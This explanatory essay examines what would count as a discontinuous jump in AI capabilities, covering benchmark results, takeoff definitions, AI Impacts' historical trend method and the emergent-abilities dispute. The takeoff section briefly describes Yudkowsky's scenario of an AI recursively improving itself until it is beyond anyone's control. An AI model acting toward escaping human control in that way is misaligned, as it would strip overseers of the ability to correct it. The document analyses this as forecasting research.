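# What would count as a discontinuous jump in AI capabilities

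## What counts as a jump, and on which measure

A discontinuous jump in AI capabilities is a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, to a level well above what the earlier trend predicted. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether one lies ahead, usually as part of a larger argument about takeoff, the transition from AI with modest influence to AI that transforms the world. Much planning depends on the answer, because if one project leaps far ahead, it may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a single decision to deploy a system may matter enormously. AI Impacts gave these reasons for studying the question in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental task a human can). If instead each system is only a little better than the last, developers can deal with many faults as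 they appear, as Matthew Barnett argued in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019).

People use "jump" to describe changes in at least five quantities: the score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), the capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power, the calendar time between one level of ability and another, success at real work, and economic output. The same event can be a jump on some of these measures but not on others.

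### One release on five measures

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 7.8% for the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software that determines what a model sees, remembers and can do in a test) that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard harness it scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The rise was very large with either harness, and the foundation called it "a noticeable step-function change".

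Other benchmark scores moved much less. On ARC-AGI-2, an older test in the same series, Astra got 95.0% and Sol 92.5%, partly because Sol's score was already close to the maximum. On the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, OpenAI's table gives Astra 61.2 and Sol 60.9, but Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that compiles the index, reported a gain of six points. Even that gain only brought Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was already out, so the best available AI had not improved on that measure.

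Computing power is harder to judge because OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how much was used to train Astra. The model may have gained more ability from each unit of computing, or it may simply have used more units. The closest evidence is that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task. But prices also depend on what a company chooses to charge, so this is weak evidence about the computing needed to run Astra and no evidence about the computing used to train it.

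In calendar time, ARC-AGI-3 went from publication in March 2026 to a nearly perfect score in about six months. That is quick for a test designed to be hard for AI. But it is only one test, and people who worry about calendar time usually mean a different interval, such as the time between AI that matches humans and AI that far exceeds them.

Results on tests of real work are mixed. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench (41.4% against 18.1%), which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, but improved by about seven points on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The Remote Labor Index is a harder test that measures the share of real freelance projects an AI agent completes at least as well as a paid professional. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a rise from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, but models older than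 Astra achieved those scores.

The remaining measure is world output, the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for prices. Astra has not yet been around for a full year, and the effect of one product would be hard to pick out in the total anyway. People can therefore be right to say that AI jumped in September 2026 if they go by ARC-AGI-3, or that it didn't if they go by the Intelligence Index.

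### A jump, a bend and steady acceleration

Even on one measure, people use "jump" for changes of different shapes. Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year. The table compares that trend with a jump in level, a shift to a new rate, and a separate series that accelerates steadily from the start.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
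| Jump | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Bend | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
| Steady acceleration | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

In the jump series, the score rises 40 points in year 4, from 30 to 70, and then goes back to gaining 10 a year. That rise took one year instead of the four it would have taken on the old trend, so the series stays three years ahead of trend from then on.

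In the bend series, the score in year 4 is 50, against the 40 predicted by the trend, which is a smaller departure than in the jump series. But the yearly gain has doubled, so the score moves further from the old trend every year, and by year 7 it is higher than in the jump series. A bend can therefore matter more than a jump even if no single year stands out.

The accelerating series doubles every year. Its last step is 64 points, bigger than the leap in the jump series, but anyone who had noticed the doubling would have predicted it exactly. A straight line through years 2 and 3 would have given 12 for year 4, and the error would have grown each year after that.

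Whether there was a jump thus depends on which trend the observer extrapolates, in economic history as well as in AI. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* (February 2020) points out that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a single curve that keeps getting steeper, and that the industrial revolution also looks like a sudden explosion on the scale of millennia. Barnett's list of takeoff definitions from the same month, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, adds that a forecaster who extended the progress of the 1700s into the 1800s would have been badly wrong.

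Writers also disagree about whether a bend counts as a "discontinuity". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses the word for a sudden step in either the level or the rate of improvement. AI Impacts uses it only when an advance puts a measure substantially above its extrapolated trend, which may not happen in the first year of a bend. It is safer to use "jump" for a step in the level and "bend" for a step in the rate.

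Telling a jump from a bend takes time. If the record so far runs 10, 20, 30, 50, a next value of 60 would mean a small jump, and 70 would mean a bend. This question came up in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* asked whether the model was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend, which can't be determined from a single model. Bends do happen. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since the first "reasoning" models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older kind.

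### Why "continuous" settles so little

Many people call the alternative to a jump "continuous" progress. In mathematics the word has an exact meaning. A function *f* is continuous at a time *t* if *f*(*s*) comes as close as you like to *f*(*t*) once *s* is close enough to *t*. That rules out very little. Take the S-shaped curve

*f*(*t*) = 100 / (1 + e^(−*kt*)),

which climbs from near 0 to near 100. It gets from 1 to 99 in a time of about 9.2/*k*. If *t* counts days, then *k* = 0.025 spreads the climb over a year and *k* = 220 squeezes it into an hour. Both curves are continuous everywhere.

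Data can't settle whether AI progress is continuous in the strict sense. The record has one data point for each model, and a continuous curve can be drawn through any finite set of points with different dates. But the best score to date stays flat between releases and steps up at each record, so it is strictly discontinuous every time, even when the improvement is a tenth of a point. Barnett's list includes the complaint that "gradual" or "incremental" would describe the idea better, because a function can be continuous without being gradual. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the example of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no spot on its face is much higher than the spot a millimeter away.

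Barnett and others used "continuous" to mean that AI follows roughly the path that past progress would have led people to expect. Progress can therefore be fast, meaning the path is steep, without being discontinuous, meaning it breaks with the earlier path. Barnett's example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, an early kind of image generator. In 2014 GANs made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 their faces were nearly photorealistic, but no project on the way leapt far beyond the one before. A discontinuous change can also be small. If a score that has been gaining 0.1 a year gains 1.0 in one year, it has made ten years of progress in one, but the change may still be too small for any user to notice.

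AI Impacts thought that a decisive lead arguably requires a jump. Barnett disagreed, pointing to the rifle, which improved a little every decade and still gave the countries that could make it a large advantage over those that couldn't. I find Barnett more convincing, because a lead depends on the distance between rivals, and steady progress can create that distance if some rivals aren't making the same progress.

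### How people came to talk past each other

The modern argument began in 2008 with a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Both expected very fast change eventually, according to AISafety.info's glossary. Yudkowsky expected it to be sudden and local. In his scenario, which became known as "foom", one AI would improve its own design, use the improved design to improve itself again, and soon be beyond anyone's control. Hanson expected a broader process with no project far ahead of the rest, but he also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they would last, from minutes to centuries. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year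 period before it first doubles within a single year.

By February 2020 Barnett had noticed that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often turned out, when asked, to mean something quite unexpected. Hence the list. These are some of its entries:

| Whose definition | What decides the matter | The sudden case |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The gap between one AI system and the rest of the world | One system outgrows the world's ability to control it |
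| Bostrom | Clock time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes to days |
| Katja Grace of AI Impacts | Distance from the extrapolated trend | An advance worth many years of past progress |
| Christiano | The order in which doublings of world output come | A one-year doubling with no complete four-year doubling before it |
| Tobias Baumann | The share of economic activity due to autonomous AI | The share rises very quickly |

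These definitions can classify the same history in opposite ways. In one hypothetical case, AI improves along its old trend for a decade, with several companies at about the same level. It then goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in eighteen months. World output grows by 3% a year until near the end, then doubles in a year. This is not a hard takeoff by Yudkowsky's definition, because no single system pulled far ahead of the others. By Grace's definition, there is no discontinuity in AI capability. On Bostrom's scale, it is a moderate takeoff. By Christiano's test, it is a fast takeoff, because an economy growing at 3% a year takes more than twenty years to double, so there was no four-year doubling before the one-year doubling.

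The example is plausible. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which the part driven by AI speeds up for years but stays too small to noticeably affect total output until AI is nearly transformative. In that scenario, the technology improves gradually, but growth in total output picks up quickly.

The people in this debate disagreed less than their different terms suggested. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes an interview in which Christiano said the field roughly agreed that progress would be very fast by the time AI reached human level. The main dispute, he said, was over what would happen before AI reached human level. Christiano expected the world to have changed a great deal by that point. Yudkowsky's older argument depended on a threshold below which an AI's attempts to improve itself stall and above which they build on each other.

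"Slow" was an especially misleading word for Christiano's view, because listeners took it to mean that powerful AI was far off or that there would be plenty of time to react. But if weaker AI speeds up research before stronger AI exists, the stronger AI arrives sooner, so a "slow" takeoff could finish before a "fast" one would have started. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* concludes that, if the problem is equally hard in both cases, continuous progress reaches human level earlier than progress with a sudden break.

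A later proposal was to replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or with "soft" and "hard", which describe the shape of the path rather than its date. Critics said that a smooth takeoff can still be short, and that it might feel very sharp to an ordinary person living through it. Some preferred to drop paired adjectives, name a starting point and an end point, and say how many years they expected between them. This is clumsier, but it lets two people find out whether they disagree.

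### Fluid abstraction

A jump might come from a breakthrough in fluid abstraction, which means working out a new rule or concept from a few examples and using it in an unfamiliar situation. The idea goes back to François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how skilled it already is at any particular task. His measure accounts for the range of tasks, how much each one differs from what the system has met before, what the system knew at the start, and how much practice it needed. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. They would have the same chess rating, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent, at least at chess.

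*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few grids before and after a hidden transformation, and that the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid without help from memorized solutions. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark replaces these puzzles with turn-based games, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC Prize declined to call Astra's near-perfect score proof of general intelligence because the games have fixed rules and definite endings.

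## Departure from a historical trend, measured in years of progress

AI Impacts has the most fully developed method for measuring a jump against a past trend, which is to count how many years early an advance arrived. Between 2015 and 2020, its researchers searched the history of ships, bridges, bombs, cotton gins and much else for advances that came far earlier than past trends predicted, to learn how surprising it would be if AI produced one.

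### Turning a record into years

The first step is to pick a metric, and a single invention can affect many. For the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibers from seeds, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton and the number of injured workers, among others. The researchers often used whichever metrics had usable data. They left out metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and obscure ones that someone could construct just to contain a jump.

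Next they collected the record values over time and decided, for each new record, what the previous trend had been. They assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly had another shape, and favored the exponential in doubtful cases. They calculated the rate of past progress as the average rate between the first and last records in the chosen period, rather than from a line of best fit. They kept the same trend after one unusually fast record, but started a new, steeper one after two in a row.

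Suppose the earlier trend runs from a value *m*₀ in year *t*₀ to *m*₁ in year *t*₁, and a new record *m*₂ arrives in year *t*₂. On a straight line, the yearly gain is

*r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀),

and the new record is ahead of trend by

(*m*₂ − *m*₁) / *r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁) years.

The size of a jump is the time the old rate would have needed to produce the gain, minus the time that actually passed. In AI Impacts' example, a metric gains 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so the record is 95 years ahead of the trend.

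On an exponential trend, the growth rate is

*g* = ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The trend predicts a level of *p* = *m*₁e^(*g*(*t*₂ − *t*₁)) for the year of the new record, which is therefore ahead by

ln(*m*₂ / *p*) / *g* years.

A metric that doubles every year has *g* = ln 2, or about 0.69. If it stood at 100 last year, the prediction for this year is 200. A new record of 1,600 is eight times the prediction, and ln 8 / ln 2 = 3, so the record is three years ahead of the trend.

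Both formulas subtract the time that passed. If a metric does not change for a century and then makes the expected century of progress all at once, it is back on trend, so the formulas do not count this as a jump.

AI Impacts counted a departure as a discontinuity only if it was at least ten years ahead of the past trend. It labeled departures of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and those of 100 years or more "large". But if the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a new point will often miss any line drawn through them. So a researcher also judged, without a formula, whether each case was a clear break from an established trend, and labeled it "robust" if it was.

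### What the search found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in April 2020, covers 38 trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the findings, puts the number at 37. The researchers found 63 events that put at least one metric ten or more years ahead. Ten events produced large, robust jumps and five produced moderate, robust ones. The other 48 stood out only against trends too unclear to make much of. These are the ten:

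| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | The same | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
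| 1919 | First nonstop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

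Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Trends averaged only about one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. Early in the project, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years of progress and considered them rare. By 2020 Katja Grace, who led the work, thought they were more common, though still not very common.

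Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If the pattern is real, more fast progress may follow a jump. Grace presented the pattern as a quick observation that someone should check.

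The researchers also found that features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for all other metrics. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements to metrics they care a lot about, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find.

The investigation included two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend, in 2008, stands out.

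### The bomb, the airplane and the giant ship

The atomic bomb is the most famous of these jumps. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, around the year 800, rates about 0.5, the best chemical explosive of 1942 about 1.85, and the bomb of 1945 about 4,500. The growth rate from 800 to 1942 was ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142, or about 0.00115 a year. At that rate, the bomb came about 6,800 years early.

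The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons also followed a surge in spending. The Manhattan Project cost the United States $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, only a few years after physicists had come to believe that such a weapon was possible. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, argued that the spending mostly didn't cause the jump. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so a first bomb only slightly better than TNT was not really an option. A commenter replied that weak nuclear weapons do exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. But the Davy Crockett was also a small device, so its yield per kilogram is much closer to that of other nuclear weapons.

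The arithmetic supports Grace's view. If a country that spent less had built the first bomb in 1995, the bomb would still have been about 6,750 years ahead of the trend. The spending brought the date forward but barely changed the size of the jump.

Early nuclear weapons may not have been a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 including a share of the development cost. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. All figures are in 2014 dollars. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb.

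The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Airplanes had reached that speed gradually. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the record liners a few years later. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Airplanes kept getting faster for the next sixteen years, but none of that progress affected the transatlantic record until one could fly far enough to make the crossing. Slow improvement in range and speed therefore produced a sudden jump of 351 years on a metric that combined the two.

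Money played a larger part in the jump in ship size made by the *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) describes a ship about six times as large by volume as any other afloat. No one built a longer ship for more than forty years. New methods of building in iron helped make the *Great Eastern* possible, but its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, and his backers also paid for a ship far larger than the market wanted. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and its owners eventually sold it. The buyers used it to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable, another of the ten jumps.

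### How the choice of curve changes the answer

The *Great Eastern* also shows how the method can go wrong. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used those of the British Royal Navy. These had grown from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, on an old measure of cargo capacity. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, which put it 416 years ahead of an exponential trend.

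But a hyperbola fits the growth of the navy's ships better than an exponential does. On this curve, tonnage grows faster and faster until it reaches infinity on a definite date. If *T* is tonnage, 1/*T*³ falls along a nearly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869. The curve therefore predicts a ship of any size by about 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about 11 years ahead. The navy's own ships have eleven jumps in tonnage on the usual trends and none on the hyperbola.

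Neither answer is satisfactory. The hyperbola fit the past well but predicted infinitely large ships, and 416 years seems too many for a record that stood for about forty. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, independent researcher Nuño Sempere used a simpler measure, the time until a longer ship appeared. That happened in 1899, so Sempere put the jump at 41 years. This measure needs no curve, but nobody could have calculated it in 1858.

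Estimates from ordinary curves can differ nearly as much. The record span for a suspension bridge rose from 176 meters in 1826 to 564 in 1929, and the George Washington Bridge then took it to about 1,067. The bridge was more than 130 years ahead of a straight line through the first two records, but only about 54 years ahead of an exponential through them, which would make the jump moderate instead of large.

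Sempere found the same problem in the record times for traveling around the world. In 1961 the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin cut the record from about two days to under two hours. Measured against a straight line through the earlier times, his flight was one year ahead of trend, too little to count as a jump. If each halving of the time counts as equal progress, it was 27.5 years ahead. The second measure is more sensible here, because the straight line soon predicts negative travel times.

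Measuring a departure from a past trend is difficult partly because people use trends both to describe what happened and to estimate how wrong a forecaster would have been at the time (Korzekwa, 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*). In 1919 it was unclear whether steamship speeds were rising linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, which gives the jump of 351 years. A forecaster who had assumed an exponential trend would have been wrong by only about 100 years.

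The formula puts the second transatlantic telegraph cable 1,335 years ahead of the trend, although it worked about as well as other good cables of its day. The first had taken 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within about a month. By the time of the second, anyone thinking about transatlantic messages knew that a normal cable would transform them. They would have wondered when someone would pay for another attempt, and they could not have predicted that from a line through the old records.

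AI Impacts concentrated on description because it allows comparisons between technologies and doesn't require guessing what an imaginary forecaster knew. That is reasonable for history, but people planning for AI are in the forecaster's position and don't have the later data that would show which curve was right.

Gaps in the record can also make jumps look larger than they were. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, while Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 appears 10 to 25 years ahead. This is most likely because the records of other early machines are missing. When a trend is very slow, even a small improvement can count as a large jump. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence by about two meters, which counts as more than 100 years of progress.

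The "robust" label is meant to exclude such cases. Of the 88 jumps the formula picks up across all the metrics, the researchers judged only 20 to be robust. Sempere thinks this is too strict because it also excludes real jumps that are poorly documented. For example, the price of books seems to have fallen sharply after the invention of printing, but AI Impacts does not count that as a robust jump.

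### How common jumps are

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, gathering about ninety suggestions from friends, social media and a bounty, and looking online for pictures of abrupt graphs. Its finding that 32% of trends had a large, robust jump is therefore only a loose upper bound for similar technologies, as AI Impacts says.

To get a fairer sample, Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a list of technologies that Wikipedia's editors had compiled for other reasons. Sempere read up on 50 of them and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had big jumps, including aviation, printing, radar and transistors. Sempere assumed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, or roughly 10%. Among technologies that did jump, the average wait was 88 years, counting from 1750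 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will jump at some point, and about 0.1% a year for one picked at random.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two projects had measured different stages of the same search. AI Impacts had started with technologies that someone already suspected of a jump, dropped the weak candidates after a quick look, and calculated its 32% from the rest. Sempere's 24% was closer to the share of all technologies that would have become strong candidates. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, which is close to Sempere's estimate. The researcher found 8% reasonable but possibly too high, because some entries on the list, such as robotics, are whole fields with many separate trends, and a jump in any one trend is enough for the field to count as a "yes".

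Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones. This is weak evidence, because it covers only 50 technologies and relies on one person's judgments. I think the reply is right in principle, and it matters for AI because AI is a very broad field. A jump somewhere in AI is much more likely than a jump on any particular metric, but many of the possible jumps would have little strategic importance. The researcher's example was that a jump in diagnosing cancer would be less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

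For AI itself, Sempere raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point and, if there is to be one, a 2% chance of it each year. Together these imply about a 10% chance within twenty years. Sempere said the adjustment was not principled and came from general forecasting experience. Sempere made it partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed like it might itself have been a jump.

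Several commenters disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a discontinuous jump. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while the largest earlier language model had 17 billion. But OpenAI had built it to test whether a known relationship between size and performance would continue to hold, and it did. One commenter argued that any jump would therefore be in investment, which is easier to see coming than a jump in technology. Another answered that the researchers' expectations were irrelevant, and that only the size and speed of the improvement over the previous best result mattered. The second commenter is right by AI Impacts' definition, since several of the historical jumps it identified also came from sudden increases in investment. But the first had a good point about forecasting, because budgets often give advance warning.

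A more basic objection was that the exercise is nearly useless for judging risk. With enough hindsight, the commenter wrote, even the Industrial Revolution or the coronavirus pandemic follows a smooth line on some graph, but that didn't help people who weren't watching the graph. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether a change came too suddenly for other groups to respond. European ships improved steadily, for instance, but to the Aztecs the change was sudden. Sempere replied that he had counted radar as a jump despite its small intermediate steps, and that radar did take German submarines by surprise. That answers the charge of explaining every jump away, but not the point about the Aztecs, because a development that follows a trend is predictable only to people who know the trend.

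### Ten years is a long time in a fast field

AI Impacts used the same thresholds for pyramids and for chess programs, but the size of the jump needed to meet them depends on how fast the metric was already growing. To be *D* years ahead, a metric that doubles every *T* years has to beat its prediction by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*).

| Doubling time | Factor needed for 10 years ahead | Factor needed for 100 years ahead |
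|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.07 | 2 |
| 10 years | 2 | 1,024 |
| 1 year | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |
| 4 months | about 1 billion | about 10⁹⁰ |

An advance 7% better than predicted is enough for a moderate jump in a metric that doubles once a century, but if the metric doubles every year, an advance can be 500 times better than predicted and still not qualify as one. Most metrics that improve this fast cannot reach the threshold for a large jump.

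Measuring jumps in years of progress can give odd results. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret government project that spends about $1 trillion on AI at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. The computing power behind the largest AI systems had been growing so quickly that this ten-thousandfold leap would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend. The commenter took this as evidence that a jump in AI was unlikely. I think it is better evidence that ten years is the wrong threshold for AI, since such a project is exactly what people who worry about jumps have in mind.

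One remedy is to report how many doublings ahead an advance is, as well as how many years. Another is to compare the surprise with the usual size of forecasting errors. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the falling costs of many technologies as a random walk with drift. In its simplest form this means that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random one. If the random part has a standard deviation of *s*, a result one year later is surprising to the degree

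ln(*m*₂ / *p*) / *s*.

A metric that doubles every year and lands at eight times its predicted value is three years ahead of trend, however much it has varied in the past. Whether that is unusual depends on *s*, the standard deviation of its past departures from trend in natural log units. The result is about three standard deviations out, which is rare, if *s* is 0.7, but only about one, which is common, if *s* is 2. Reporting the departure in standard deviations would quantify something AI Impacts left to a researcher's judgment. But estimating *s* takes a long record, which AI's combined indices and ARC-AGI scores don't have yet.

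## Jumps in the score on a single benchmark

Most benchmark scores have to lie between 0% and 100%. When a model's ability grows steadily, its score changes little near either end of that range and quickly in between. A sudden rise in the score may therefore come from the way the test converts ability into points.

### How steady gains produce a sudden score

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a sudden rise in a benchmark score to an athlete learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. Training raises the athlete's average jump smoothly, but the share of attempts that clear the hurdle rises sharply when that average is close to one meter. Suppose the jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters. Raising the average from 50 centimeters to 90 increases the share of successful attempts only from almost zero to about 2%. The share then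 reaches 50% at an average of 100 centimeters and 98% at 110.

A simple model of a benchmark gives the same S-shaped curve. If *a* is a model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the test, then

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The table applies the formula to an easier test (*d* = 4) and a harder one (*d* = 8).

| Ability | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
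|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Harder test | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each column to the next. On the easier test, raising ability from 2 to 4 adds 38 points to the score, but raising it from 8 to 10 adds less than two. Real tests vary in how steeply scores rise in the middle. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them, while a wide mix of difficulties makes the rise more gradual. The formula also requires ability to be measured in equal units, which is hard to do in practice.

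### When every step has to be right

Scores can rise even more suddenly if a task has many steps and the test gives credit only when all of them are right. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. Raising *p* from 90% to 98% raises the success rate on the whole task from about 12% to 67%.

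| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before a model's chance of finishing it falls to *s*. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, the answer is about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% chance of finishing, that is 69 steps at *p* = 99% and 693 at *p* = 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of 0.9 percentage points, although the model could now handle tasks ten times as long.

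They also tried this on real models. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although their scores on the first step were almost the same.

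The formula is only a rough guide, because steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, though models that reasoned before answering did not. Models can also notice an error and fix it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted results on software tasks well, but in 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that the success rates can't determine whether it does, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls during each task.

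### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about sudden jumps in scores concerns model size rather than time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper compares models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then did much better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

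Experts could be misled by a benchmark score that stays flat as models grow. GPT-3 failed a test of what words mean in context, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. But Google's PaLM passed the test after much more training, with no major change in design. If abilities can appear this way, a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. On six tasks, they looked at cross-entropy loss, a penalty that shrinks as a model assigns higher probability to the right answer. The loss was falling even while the scores were still close to chance. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit could fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for.

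In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most such jumps came from how answers were scored. They had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model. They then rescored the same answers by "token edit distance", roughly the number of digits that must be changed to correct an answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size.

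They also wrote more test questions and found that the small models' accuracy was very low but not zero. A short test can easily miss this. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will get all five digits right in only 0.24% of its answers, so it will score zero on a 100-question test nearly four times out of five.

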